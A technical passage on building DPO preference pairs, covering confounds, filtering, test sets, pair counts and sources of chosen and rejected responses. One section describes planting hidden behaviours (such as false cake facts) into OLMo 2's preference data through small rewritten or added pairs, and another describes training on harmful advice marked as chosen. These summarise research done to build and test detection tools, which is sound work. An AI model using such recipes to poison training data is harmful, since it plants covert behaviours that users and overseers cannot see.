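OpenAI sensibly made two calls per question, because a model that writes both responses in one call has the first in its context when it writes the second. Puri and Prakash warn that it may then write them as a deliberate contrast and add stylistic cues unrelated to the intended difference. For example, one response might sound careless and the other like a correction of it. The trained model could then learn these cues instead of the content.

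Puri and Prakash therefore generated the prompts and harmful responses first and the sound responses in a separate pass. They told the model writing the sound responses to answer only the question, never to present the answer as a correction, and not to recommend a doctor by default. For each batch, they also set the length and amount of hedging independently of which response would be chosen. In the medical set, the two sets of responses averaged 221 and 235 tokens and had almost the same number of hedging words. Separate passes are an easy precaution, but Puri and Prakash did not test how much better the pairs were than pairs generated in a single call.

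For comparison, Puri and Prakash built 1,000 pairs without matching style. Both responses in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the politer one was chosen. The polite responses were 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark, compared with none of the rejected ones. Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it on other data, where the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The polite responses also tended to be less specific. In one example about afternoon headaches, the polite response left out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, which the rejected one had named as possible causes. Training for politeness on such data could make an assistant vaguer.

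If several models write the responses, each model should write some for every type of prompt. Curci and colleagues show that using several models weakens a style cue only to the extent that the models vary within each domain. If one model wrote all the billing answers and another wrote all the technical ones, each domain would still have its own style cue.

NVIDIA's guide instead labels responses after generating them. One model answers each prompt twice, at temperatures of 0.9 and 0.3, and a judge picks the more helpful and correct response. This is suitable for general quality, but it produces few usable pairs for a rare behaviour. If a model asks a clarifying question in 10% of its responses to ambiguous requests, exactly one of two independent responses will include such a question only 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In most of the other pairs, neither response includes one, so the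 judge has to choose on some other basis. Using separate instructions to generate the chosen and rejected responses avoids these unusable pairs.

### Four ways to build the pairs

Developers can also use existing pairs. Szablewski and colleagues wanted models with known, unusual behaviours to test tools for detecting such behaviours from a model's internal workings. To make the training realistic, they hid the behaviours in the 378,301 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI had used to train OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They considered four methods.

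| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels | Swap the labels where only the rejected response shows the behaviour | The behaviour must already occur in the data |
| Rewriting chosen responses | A language model adds the behaviour to the chosen response and leaves the rejected one alone | The trigger must already occur in the data |
| Adapting outside pairs | Take a pair from another dataset, add the behaviour to its chosen response and use the original version as the rejected one | Some other dataset must contain the trigger |
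| Generating new pairs | A language model writes the prompt and two responses that differ only in the behaviour | The prompts may not resemble real ones |

Flipping the labels on existing preference pairs was abandoned after early experiments. It works only when the two responses in some pairs already differ in the target behaviour, which rules out most unusual behaviours. It also reverses judgements that people or models made for good reasons. For example, a clarifying question may have lost to a direct answer because the request was already clear, in which case flipping the labels would reward needless questions.

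The other methods introduce different confounds. Rewriting keeps whatever made the original chosen response better, so the pair still trains for general quality. But the rewritten response carries the style of the rewriting model, Gemini 3 Flash, while the rejected one does not. Szablewski and colleagues used several different rewriting prompts to reduce such artefacts. Adapting an outside pair keeps the two responses closer in content, because one is an edited version of the other, but the edit can leave traces of style. With new pairs, one model can write both responses, but it also writes the prompts. The subscription assistant would probably need new pairs, because general datasets contain few requests that come with an account record.

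In each of the three main cases, the altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the dataset. The expression rate is the share of responses to 435 trigger prompts that showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Method | Share of the dataset | Expression rate before | Expression rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Italian food when food comes up | Rewriting | about 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Mentioning submarines in military contexts | Adapting outside pairs | 1.8% | 20.7% | 80.5% |
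| Stating false facts about baking cakes | New pairs | about 2.4% | 3.2% | 30.6% |

A few thousand pairs thus had a clear effect even among hundreds of thousands of others. The table does not rank the methods, since each one produced a different behaviour. The researchers also trained seven versions of each model, including some with SFT and some with DPO on a finished model, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions expressed the behaviour about equally often. Almost all ended up within six percentage points of the version in the table. Training could therefore have raised the rate for Italian food above 11.5%.

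The behaviour rarely leaked into responses to control prompts. Across all the trained versions in the main results, it appeared in 0.14% of these responses on average and 1.0% at most, compared with 0.02% for untrained models. Models that followed a written instruction instead leaked on 1.5% to 12.5% of control prompts, even after the researchers revised the instructions to prevent it. The control prompts were an easy test because they came from a general chat dataset, and a language model had removed any within the trigger's subject area. The figures are therefore weak evidence about near misses, such as a story with a restaurant scene in the Italian-food case.

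### Filtering the pairs

The first filter compares each response with the specification. For the subscription assistant, the chosen response in a trigger pair must contain exactly one question, and the rejected response must act on a plausible reading of the request. A rejected response that cancels a plan the customer doesn't have would teach the model to avoid an error it may never make. The question must also be useful. *Let Me Clarify* describes earlier work in which researchers simulated the rest of the conversation and scored each candidate question by the accuracy of the final answer. The same test would remove questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which have the right form but don't resolve the ambiguity in the request.

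As a second filter, the developer can check for surface cues by training a simple classifier to identify the chosen response from length, punctuation and formatting alone. If the classifier succeeds, the trained model could learn the same cues. For the subscription data, the developer should give the classifier the trigger and control pairs together, without the requests. With the mirrored design, its accuracy should then be close to 50%.

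This check is still needed when the two responses in each pair are matched for length. *Style over Substance* (2026) tested how well people's preferences between two descriptions of emotion could be predicted without reading either. A classifier given only the length and source of each description scored 65.8, where random guessing would score about 50. Judges built on 7-billion-parameter models, which were given the descriptions themselves, scored between 66 and 67. The classifier still scored 64.4 on pairs of similar length, because knowing which model wrote a description helped it more than knowing the length.

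A surface cue can also make training look unusually successful. Curci and colleagues found that training margins and accuracy were substantially higher when the same two models wrote all the chosen and all the rejected responses. Near-perfect accuracy early in training is therefore a reason to recheck the data.

Duplicates are easier to remove. Szablewski and colleagues found after their experiments that about 36% of one dataset in their training mix was duplicates. Duplicates give some examples extra weight, and the same prompt can end up in both the training set and the test set.

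### Holding out a test set

Before training, the developer should set aside test prompts by source, so that each group of related prompts, such as all the variants of one seed question, is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If "cancel my plan" is in the training set, then testing on "please cancel my plan" shows little more than whether the model has memorised the training example.

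A different weakness in OpenAI's demonstration is that almost all of its test questions are variants of the tenth seed, which asks about faster shipping. The code lists the questions in seed order and takes the last 50 for testing without shuffling. The reported gain of 0.45 therefore mainly concerns that subject, and might be different for complaints about a broken product. Holding out several whole groups at random would test new subjects without depending on just one.

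The subscription assistant needs three test sets: ambiguous requests to measure the expression rate, ordinary requests to measure leakage, and near misses to test for leakage more strictly. People should check at least some of the labels. Jian and colleagues recruited 12 volunteers to select test questions that were truly ambiguous and resembled real ones.

A language model can score the responses if the developer first checks its scores against trusted labels. Szablewski and colleagues ran this check on 500 trigger and 500 control examples for each behaviour. Their judge was right 99.2% of the time about false cake facts but only 88.6% of the time about favouring Italian food, which is more a matter of opinion. An error rate of 11.4% can seriously distort the measurement when the behaviour's true rate is 11.5%.

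The size of the test set determines how small a change it can detect. For an expression rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 435 prompts and a rate of 80.5%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. With 50 prompts and a rate of 50%, it is 7 points, so a difference of 10 points between two versions could easily be chance. Measuring leakage takes more prompts because leakage is rare. If none of 1,000 control responses shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

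### How many pairs are needed

OpenAI recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, although its own demonstration trained on 400. Large projects use more. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, built over 100,000 pairs to improve a small chat model's writing, instruction following and safety, but a single behaviour can need far fewer.

| Work | Training pairs | Measure | Before | After |
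|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szablewski and colleagues, submarines, Gemma 3 1B | 192, half of them unrelated | Expression rate | 15.2% | 78.2% |
| Szablewski and colleagues, submarines, OLMo 2 1B | 368 | Expression rate | 20.7% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI, brand voice | 400 | Judge's score, 0 to 4 | 2.525 | 2.975 |
| Ellinger and Groh, unclear references | 1,388 | Acceptable responses | 13.5% | 96.5% |

About a hundred preference pairs on the subject were enough to make Gemma mention submarines in most military contexts. This behaviour is easy to learn because the model only has to add a familiar word when a topic comes up. The subscription assistant's behaviour is harder because it has to judge whether each request is ambiguous and learn when not to ask.

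The number of pairs needed also depends on the model, and a number that works for one may be far too small for another. Puri and Prakash trained two models of about the same size on the same 1,000 pairs of financial advice, with the harmful response marked as chosen. On new pairs, they measured how often each model gave the harmful response a higher average probability per token than the other response. This rate rose from 24.8% to 71.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 22.5% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B.

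Additional pairs help less if they reuse the same prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO after SFT to improve a small model's sonnets. A score for overlap with the reference text rose by 0.28 points with 65 pairs and by 0.19 with 97 pairs, but did not rise with 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts. Differences this small may be noise, but the extra rejected responses had no visible benefit. Choosing good pairs can also matter more than having many. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combined the best parts of several public preference datasets into a smaller mixture, which outperformed the larger individual datasets on a range of general tests.

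Behaviours that go against a common stylistic preference may need more examples. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models to predict human preferences, which usually favour longer responses. The models quickly learned the pairs where the longer response won. On pairs where the shorter one won, accuracy started at 57% and rose by about the same small amount each time the data doubled. The subscription example is the harder case because a short question has to beat a complete-looking answer.

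Given these results, a few hundred varied pairs is a reasonable first attempt for a simple behaviour, and a thousand or more for one that depends on judging the prompt. The developer can then train on a quarter, half and all of the data and compare the expression rates. If the rate is still rising at the full size, more pairs will probably help. If it has levelled off below the target, the problem is more likely to be in the responses or the specification.

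## Where the chosen responses come from

Chosen responses can come from people, a stronger model, or the model being trained, either under temporary instructions or after someone has edited its answers. Each source can show the target behaviour, but it also brings its own vocabulary, knowledge and mistakes, and training makes those more likely too unless the rejected responses share them.

### Human writing

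People can supply wording that is hard to get from a model by prompting, such as the phrases a company's support staff actually use. But the model being trained may give this wording a very low probability, in which case training has to change the model a great deal. Li and colleagues, who develop the Index models at the Chinese video company Bilibili, had this problem when they built pairs for refusing unsafe requests. They compared chosen responses taken from a collection of human-written refusals with ones the SFT model wrote after a system prompt told it to refuse.

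Li and colleagues used refusals generated by the model itself instead of human-written ones. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model assigned them low probability, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Li and colleagues report that the model's own refusals avoided these side effects but give no figures for the comparison.

Their example suggests a second cause of the excess refusals. When a user asks how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises, declines to answer "for now" and invites another question. That reply would fit any request, whereas the model's own refusal mentions computer viruses. Pairs with the stock reply reward a refusal unconnected to the harmful request, so the excess refusals may be due to generic wording as much as to human authorship. Writers can avoid this part of the problem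 by making each chosen response specific to its prompt.

### A stronger model

A stronger model writes faster than people do and can usually act out a persona from a description. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, give a complete recipe for doing this. They trained eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The first part of the recipe produces preference pairs:

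1. The developer writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. The developer collects prompts. Maiya and colleagues combined LIMA, a small general instruction dataset, with prompts on which the persona should show. They wrote several of these by hand for each statement and had Llama 3.3 70B write more.
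3. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen responses with the constitution in its system prompt. The prompt also gives the assistant a name, describes it as new, and forbids it to disclose its traits or add disclaimers.
4. The student, which is the model being trained, answers the same prompts without any of these instructions. Its answers are the rejected responses.
5. The developer deletes the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, so that each example contains only the user's prompt and the two responses.

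The datasets averaged about 6 million tokens. Maiya and colleagues trained with β at 0.1, 32 examples per step and a learning rate printed as 5<sup>−5</sup>, presumably meaning 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices (here of rank 64). Their loss has two terms besides the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c)+\text{a per-token penalty on divergence}$$

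The SFT term applies only to the chosen responses and has much the same effect as running SFT before DPO. The divergence penalty is meant to keep training stable.

In the introspection stage that follows, the newly trained model writes about itself. With the constitution back in its system prompt, it answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including a request to write its own Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Training ends with one pass of SFT over these 12,000 transcripts, which contain details of the persona that the constitution leaves out and that ordinary prompts rarely bring up.

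Maiya and colleagues tested the introspection stage with conversations in which the original model had written the first reply. They asked the trained model to "Tell me more" and had a classifier guess the persona from its answer. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every guess is right, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after DPO and introspection. Introspection adds about 8 million tokens of training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

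The recipe has an obvious confound, because GLM wrote every chosen response and the student wrote every rejected one. Maiya and colleagues did not test for this directly, but one of their benchmark results suggests it may matter. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with a loving persona and with one devoted to human flourishing, and to 67.2% with the malicious one. Such different personas are unlikely to affect commonsense reasoning in the same way, so something common to all the runs, such as GLM's style, probably caused the rise, unless the original measurement was too low.

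Like human writing, a stronger model's answers can be too improbable for the student. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, trained small models on mathematics and coding solutions a teacher model had produced during its own reinforcement learning. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions improved strong students, but the weaker students, which gave the chosen solutions the lowest probability, collapsed. Tiwari and colleagues therefore ran SFT on the problems the teacher always solved, and then DPO on the problems it solved only sometimes.

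For each problem, they also kept the correct solution with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher. The student tends to rank solutions similarly, especially if it belongs to the same model family. A developer with access to the student's probabilities can rank candidates by those instead, as the earlier method GRAPE does to select SFT data. For a custom behaviour, the developer should first discard the candidates that break the specification. The most probable candidate is often closest to what the model already does, so it may show the target behaviour only weakly.

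### The same model with instructions that are later removed

The model being trained can write the chosen responses itself when given an instruction that brings out the behaviour. OpenAI's brand-voice demonstration worked this way, and so did the self-generated refusals at Bilibili. Because the chosen and rejected responses then come from the same model, they reflect the same knowledge and much the same habits. They differ mainly in what the instruction changed, including side effects such as the emojis that came with friendliness. The method cannot supply a behaviour that no instruction brings out.

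Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a teacher with the same weights as the student, although they did not use preference pairs. Their target was a specific degree of caution about money. The model should value a change of *x* dollars in its own wealth at

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

and pick the option with the highest expected value of *u*. It should prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The constitution contained this formula along with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid".

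During training, the student answered 960 open-ended prompts about risky decisions without seeing the constitution. A frozen copy of the original model, with the constitution in its system prompt, then scored the student's answers token by token. For token *y<sub>t</sub>* of an answer to prompt *x*, with constitution *c*, the score was

$$d_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})$$

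Training lowers a token's probability when *d<sub>t</sub>* is positive, meaning the student gave the token more probability than the teacher did, and raises it when *d<sub>t</sub>* is negative. Because the student writes all the text, the training data never contain an improbable chosen response.

Dhoot and colleagues compared this with three baselines trained on worked answers in the same multiple-choice format as the test: SFT on 1,000 answers, SFT with 300 of those replaced by questions with tied options, and DPO on 600 pairs. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the target, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

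| Model | Before training | Prompted teacher | Best student | SFT | SFT with ties | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 84.6 | 53.7 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 85.8 | 39.3 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 47.3 | 88.6 | 13.0 |

The students beat every baseline on the Gemma models, narrowly on the larger one, but lost to SFT on one Qwen model and to DPO on the other. The comparison favours the students, because each is the best of twelve with different constitutions, while each baseline is a single run. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the question format, for example by replacing the multiple-choice menu with a budget to divide, the students beat all the baselines on the Qwen models, but the baselines did as well or better on Gemma.

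These results don't show whether self-generated chosen responses would make better DPO pairs, since the methods also differ in loss, prompts and amount of training. They are more useful as evidence of the unintended effects of training on a constitution. Despite the statement about not being timid, the best Gemma-4-31B student accepted good gambles less often, and its score on a test for excessive caution fell from 82.0% to 61.5%. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. A control constitution about a small-town mineral museum, which never mentions risk, raised Gemma-4-12B's average on the main test from 9.7% to 22.2%. Some of the apparent gain in risk aversion therefore did not come from the statements about risk.

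Instructions worded as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures that begin with "Whenever" or "When". Worked examples usually did not help and often made the results worse. A developer who writes a system prompt to generate chosen responses could also try identity statements, though Dhoot and colleagues tested them only with their own training method.

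### Edits of the model's own answers

An edit keeps most of the model's answer and changes only the part that matters. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that created chosen responses by having a second model polish the trained model's current answers. The original answers are a natural choice for the rejected responses. Because the model already gives most of the edited text a reasonable probability, this approach avoids much of the problem with responses written by humans or strong teacher models.

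The position of the edit affects how much of the two responses' log-probabilities cancels out of the margin. If both responses begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel exactly. After the first change, even identical words follow different text, so their log-probabilities cancel only approximately. Adding a refund date at the end of an answer therefore isolates the date almost perfectly, but if the date comes first, every later word can affect training.

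An edit can carry the editor's style, as with the rewritten responses in the Italian-food experiment, and the editor may change more than the developer asked for. Comparing the two versions word by word and discarding pairs with too many changes would reduce this. Edits are less suitable when the target behaviour replaces the whole answer. For example, turning "I'll cancel your Music plan now" into a question about which plan to cancel leaves almost nothing of the original.

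### How good the chosen responses need to be

The choice of source depends partly on how much quality matters, and here two studies that started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, reach different conclusions. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. In their first experiment, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and they trained on different combinations. One of their tests was AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model judges answers to general chat prompts. The results for the larger of their two datasets were:

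| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. But a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects. Better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons that held the gap roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses fixed added 1.4 and 0.8 points.

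Quality and gap changed by different amounts, but this does not explain the difference in their effects. Per point of reward-model score, better chosen responses added 4.0 and 2.3 points on the benchmark, while a wider gap added 0.9 and 0.3. Results on the other four benchmarks are less clear. In the table, better chosen responses raised their average by 2.9 points and worse rejected responses raised it by 2.1, which is too small a difference to show that chosen quality dominates. On the smaller dataset, the gains were 2.4 and 0.3.

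Geng and colleagues argue that weak chosen responses are enough if the rejected ones are weaker. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 preference dataset, where some responses come from 70-billion-parameter models and the GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. They replaced the chosen responses with ones from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected responses with ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's average across eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on the official Tülu 3 data. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, scores 57.5.

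Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o scoring responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until their source was about as capable as the model being trained, and made little difference beyond that. This second finding uses only the best dataset for each source of chosen responses, so it applies when the source of rejected responses is well chosen.

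Two datasets paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model, so even the rejected responses were very strong. Training on either dataset made the model worse. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell in these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing behaviour better than the model's own.

They explain the success of weak pairs with a simplified classifier in which each model is a direction in space, and a model is better the closer it points to the correct direction *θ\**. If *θ<sub>c</sub>* and *θ<sub>r</sub>* are the unit vectors of the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels, training moves the student along *θ<sub>c</sub>* − *θ<sub>r</sub>*. The useful part of that movement is

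$$(\theta_c-\theta_r)\cdot\theta^*=\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$$

This is positive whenever the first model is better than the second, even if both are poor. The rest of the movement consists of the two models' errors. With many dimensions, these errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's, so they rarely reinforce them. Training for too long still harms the student, however.

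The argument is weaker when the chosen responses are the student's own, because its errors then also affect the direction of training. In this case, Geng and colleagues' condition for improvement holds only if the ratio of those errors to what the model gets right is higher in the rejected model than in the student. A smaller model from the same family may meet this condition. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, its average score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

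### Whether the two findings fit together

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues also find that widening the gap stops helping after a point. If Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past that point, widening them would add little, as they observed. Both studies also find that chosen responses can be too weak. Geng and colleagues' model scored 15.8 on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and 36.1 when they came from the 3B model.

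The score of 36.1 is harder to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that the chosen responses set a ceiling. It is about twice Qwen 2.5 3B's own score of 17.8, and almost equal to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues obtained with their best responses. Chosen responses from a single small model therefore worked about as well as the top-ranked answers from a varied pool, although the comparison is rough because the prompts and training settings differed.

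Studies disagree on how much improvement to expect from chosen responses that are already better than the model's own. Pan and colleagues saw continued gains up to the best responses, while Geng and colleagues saw almost none. The two studies scored quality with different judges, so the published figures don't show whether Pan and colleagues' "low" responses were above or below the threshold. Scoring both sets of responses with the same judge would answer that. The weak-pair method doesn't work for every model, since Curci and colleagues got no average gain from it with a small OLMo 2 model.

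Judging by the two studies, chosen responses should probably be at least about as good as the model's ordinary answers and clearly better than the rejected ones. Raising their quality further improved chat benchmark results in one study and made almost no difference in the other.

### What general benchmarks leave unknown about a custom behaviour

In both studies, quality means general helpfulness and correctness. For a custom behaviour, the developer also cares how clearly the chosen response shows the behaviour, and neither study varied this while holding general quality fixed. The bold-heading experiment comes closest. Training on chosen responses with fewer headings than the model usually writes still increased its headings when the rejected responses had even fewer. But the number of headings can rise gradually, whereas an assistant either asks a clarifying question or doesn't, so choosing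 a direct answer, however good, cannot teach the subscription assistant to ask.

Conversely, a small model might write adequate questions for that assistant, since each needs only a few words. But if it sometimes offers a plan the customer doesn't have, and the rejected response doesn't make that mistake, the pair rewards the error. A general benchmark probably wouldn't detect this kind of mistake.

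Benchmarks of general ability can also stay nearly the same whether or not a model learns the behaviour. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, average scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original on all four models, but the best students' choices matched the target from 39.3% to 90.5% of the time.

A developer who is unsure which of two sources to use can collect chosen responses from both for the same few hundred prompts, keep the rejected responses the same, and train one model on each set. The expression rate then shows which source teaches the behaviour better, and the control prompts show which one makes the model use the behaviour where it shouldn't.

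## Choosing the rejected response

The chosen response shows the target behaviour, but the rejected response determines which part of it the pair teaches, because whatever the two responses share mostly cancels out. Suppose a customer of the subscription assistant has active Music and Video plans and writes "Please cancel my plan." The chosen response is "Which plan should I cancel, Music or Video?" Each row of this table pairs it with a different kind of rejected response.

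| Kind | Rejected response | What the pair mainly teaches | What it may teach by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer | "Sure, I'll cancel your Music plan now. You can keep listening until 31 May." | Ask instead of guessing | Stop giving end dates |
| Opposite behaviour | "Music and Video are both cancelled. I don't need to check." | Avoid blatant overreach | Avoid a brusque tone, and go on guessing politely |
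| Minimal edit | "Which plan should I cancel, Music or Video? I'll cancel Music for now." | Stop after the question | Keep responses short |
| Near miss | "Which plan should I cancel, when should it end, and why are you leaving?" | Ask only what is needed | Ask less often |
| Weaker model's answer | "To cancel your plan, open Settings and select Cancel." | Use the account record | Copy the chosen model's style |
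| Observed failure | "I'll assume you mean Video. It's now cancelled." | Ask instead of guessing | Guess without saying so |

These kinds of rejected response overlap, since a default answer can also be an observed failure. They differ in how the developer gets them and how likely the model is to write them.

### Default answers

A default answer is what the model writes without special instructions. Generating one takes one sample per prompt, and using it as the rejected response trains the model against its current behaviour. This directly changes what the model writes because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. If the model guesses "Music" in 30% of its responses and training cuts that to 3%, the remaining 27 percentage points have to go to other responses, though not necessarily to the chosen one.

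The drawback is that the rejected response also contains the default answer's good habits. The default answer in the table tells the customer when access ends, which a clarifying question has no reason to do, so training on hundreds of such pairs could make the assistant stop giving end dates. Mirrored control pairs counteract this because they use the same confirmation as the chosen response.

Default answers may also add less to SFT than they appear to. Pan and colleagues analyse a form of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and every rejected response is a fresh sample from the model as it stands at that moment. They prove that for small β the gradient is approximately

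$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Bigl(-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\bigr]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Bigr)$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss on the chosen responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, so the second term pulls the model back towards the reference model. With β at 0.1, the second term's weight is only 0.05.

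The reason is that the rejected half of the gradient averages out. Early in training, the weight σ(*r̂<sub>r</sub>* − *r̂<sub>c</sub>*) is close to ½ for every pair. The chosen responses then get the same upward push as in SFT, while the average downward push on the model's own samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

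If training pushes down every response in proportion to how often the model writes it, the effects cancel out on average and the probabilities don't change. The pull towards the reference model comes from each example's gradient weight differing slightly from ½.

To test this, Pan and colleagues trained the same model on the best response to each prompt, once with SFT and once with DPO, using fresh samples as the rejected responses. The last row of each block below shows their ordinary DPO run, which used the same chosen responses but always rejected the worst available response.

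| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| **Smaller dataset** | | |
| SFT | 18.7 | 64.4 |
| DPO, fresh samples rejected | 19.0 | 64.6 |
| DPO, worst response rejected | 20.9 | 65.5 |
| **Larger dataset** | | |
| SFT | 35.8 | 68.1 |
| DPO, fresh samples rejected | 37.6 | 68.6 |
| DPO, worst response rejected | 36.5 | 71.2 |

SFT and DPO with fresh samples scored similarly, as the theorem predicts, although DPO was slightly ahead on nine of the ten individual scores. The fixed bad responses helped more, raising the four-benchmark average 3.1 points above SFT on the larger dataset. A rejected response can therefore help even if, as the previous section reported, its exact quality matters less than that of the chosen one.

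### When rejected responses earn their cost

The averaging argument breaks down once the developer selects which samples to reject. Suppose the model already asks a clarifying question in a share *p* of its responses to a prompt, and the developer rejects only responses that fail to ask. The average over all responses is still zero, so pushing down the failures amounts to pushing up the model's own successes:

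$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{fails}\bigr]=\frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{succeeds}\bigr]$$

If the model asks 10% of the time, the factor is one ninth, and nearly all the training signal comes from the chosen responses. SFT would then achieve most of the same result for less money. If the model asks 90% of the time, the factor is nine, and most of the signal comes from the rejected failures. The calculation is exact only for the first training step, but it fits Together AI's advice to use DPO for refining a model that already works.

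In most projects the developer samples the rejected responses once, before training. They represent the model's behaviour fairly at first but less well as the model changes, so later training steps lower the probability of answers it has already stopped giving. When rejected responses come from elsewhere, including a few from the model itself can still help. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs with on-policy rejected responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with strong chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with weak ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With the strong chosen responses, the score on a truthfulness test also fell by about two points.

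### Opposite behaviour

A developer can generate rejected responses that show the opposite behaviour by reversing the instruction that produces the chosen ones. The contrast is then obvious, and training soon looks successful. But if the model hardly ever wrote such responses before training, suppressing them changes nothing a user would see.

For example, suppose training lowers the log-probability of the overreaching response in the table from −60 to −90, while that of the chosen response stays the same. With β at 0.1, the margin is 3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. The probability of the overreaching response falls from about 10<sup>−26</sup> to 10<sup>−39</sup>. The assistant would never have produced that response before training either, so it still guesses as often as it did, unless the training happened to generalise.

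The shape of the loss encourages this. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for one pair whose chosen and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is lowest wherever the rejected probability is near zero, whatever the probability of the chosen response. The paper proposes replacing the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With an equal mixture, suppressing the rejected response can add at most β log 2 to the margin, or 0.07 when β is 0.1. After that, the loss can fall substantially only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

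OpenAI's brand-voice pairs, which used blunt rejected responses, had this weakness. The opposite behaviour is a better choice of rejected response when the model sometimes shows it, or when the target lies on a scale, such as warmth, and the developer mainly needs to move the model in one direction along it.

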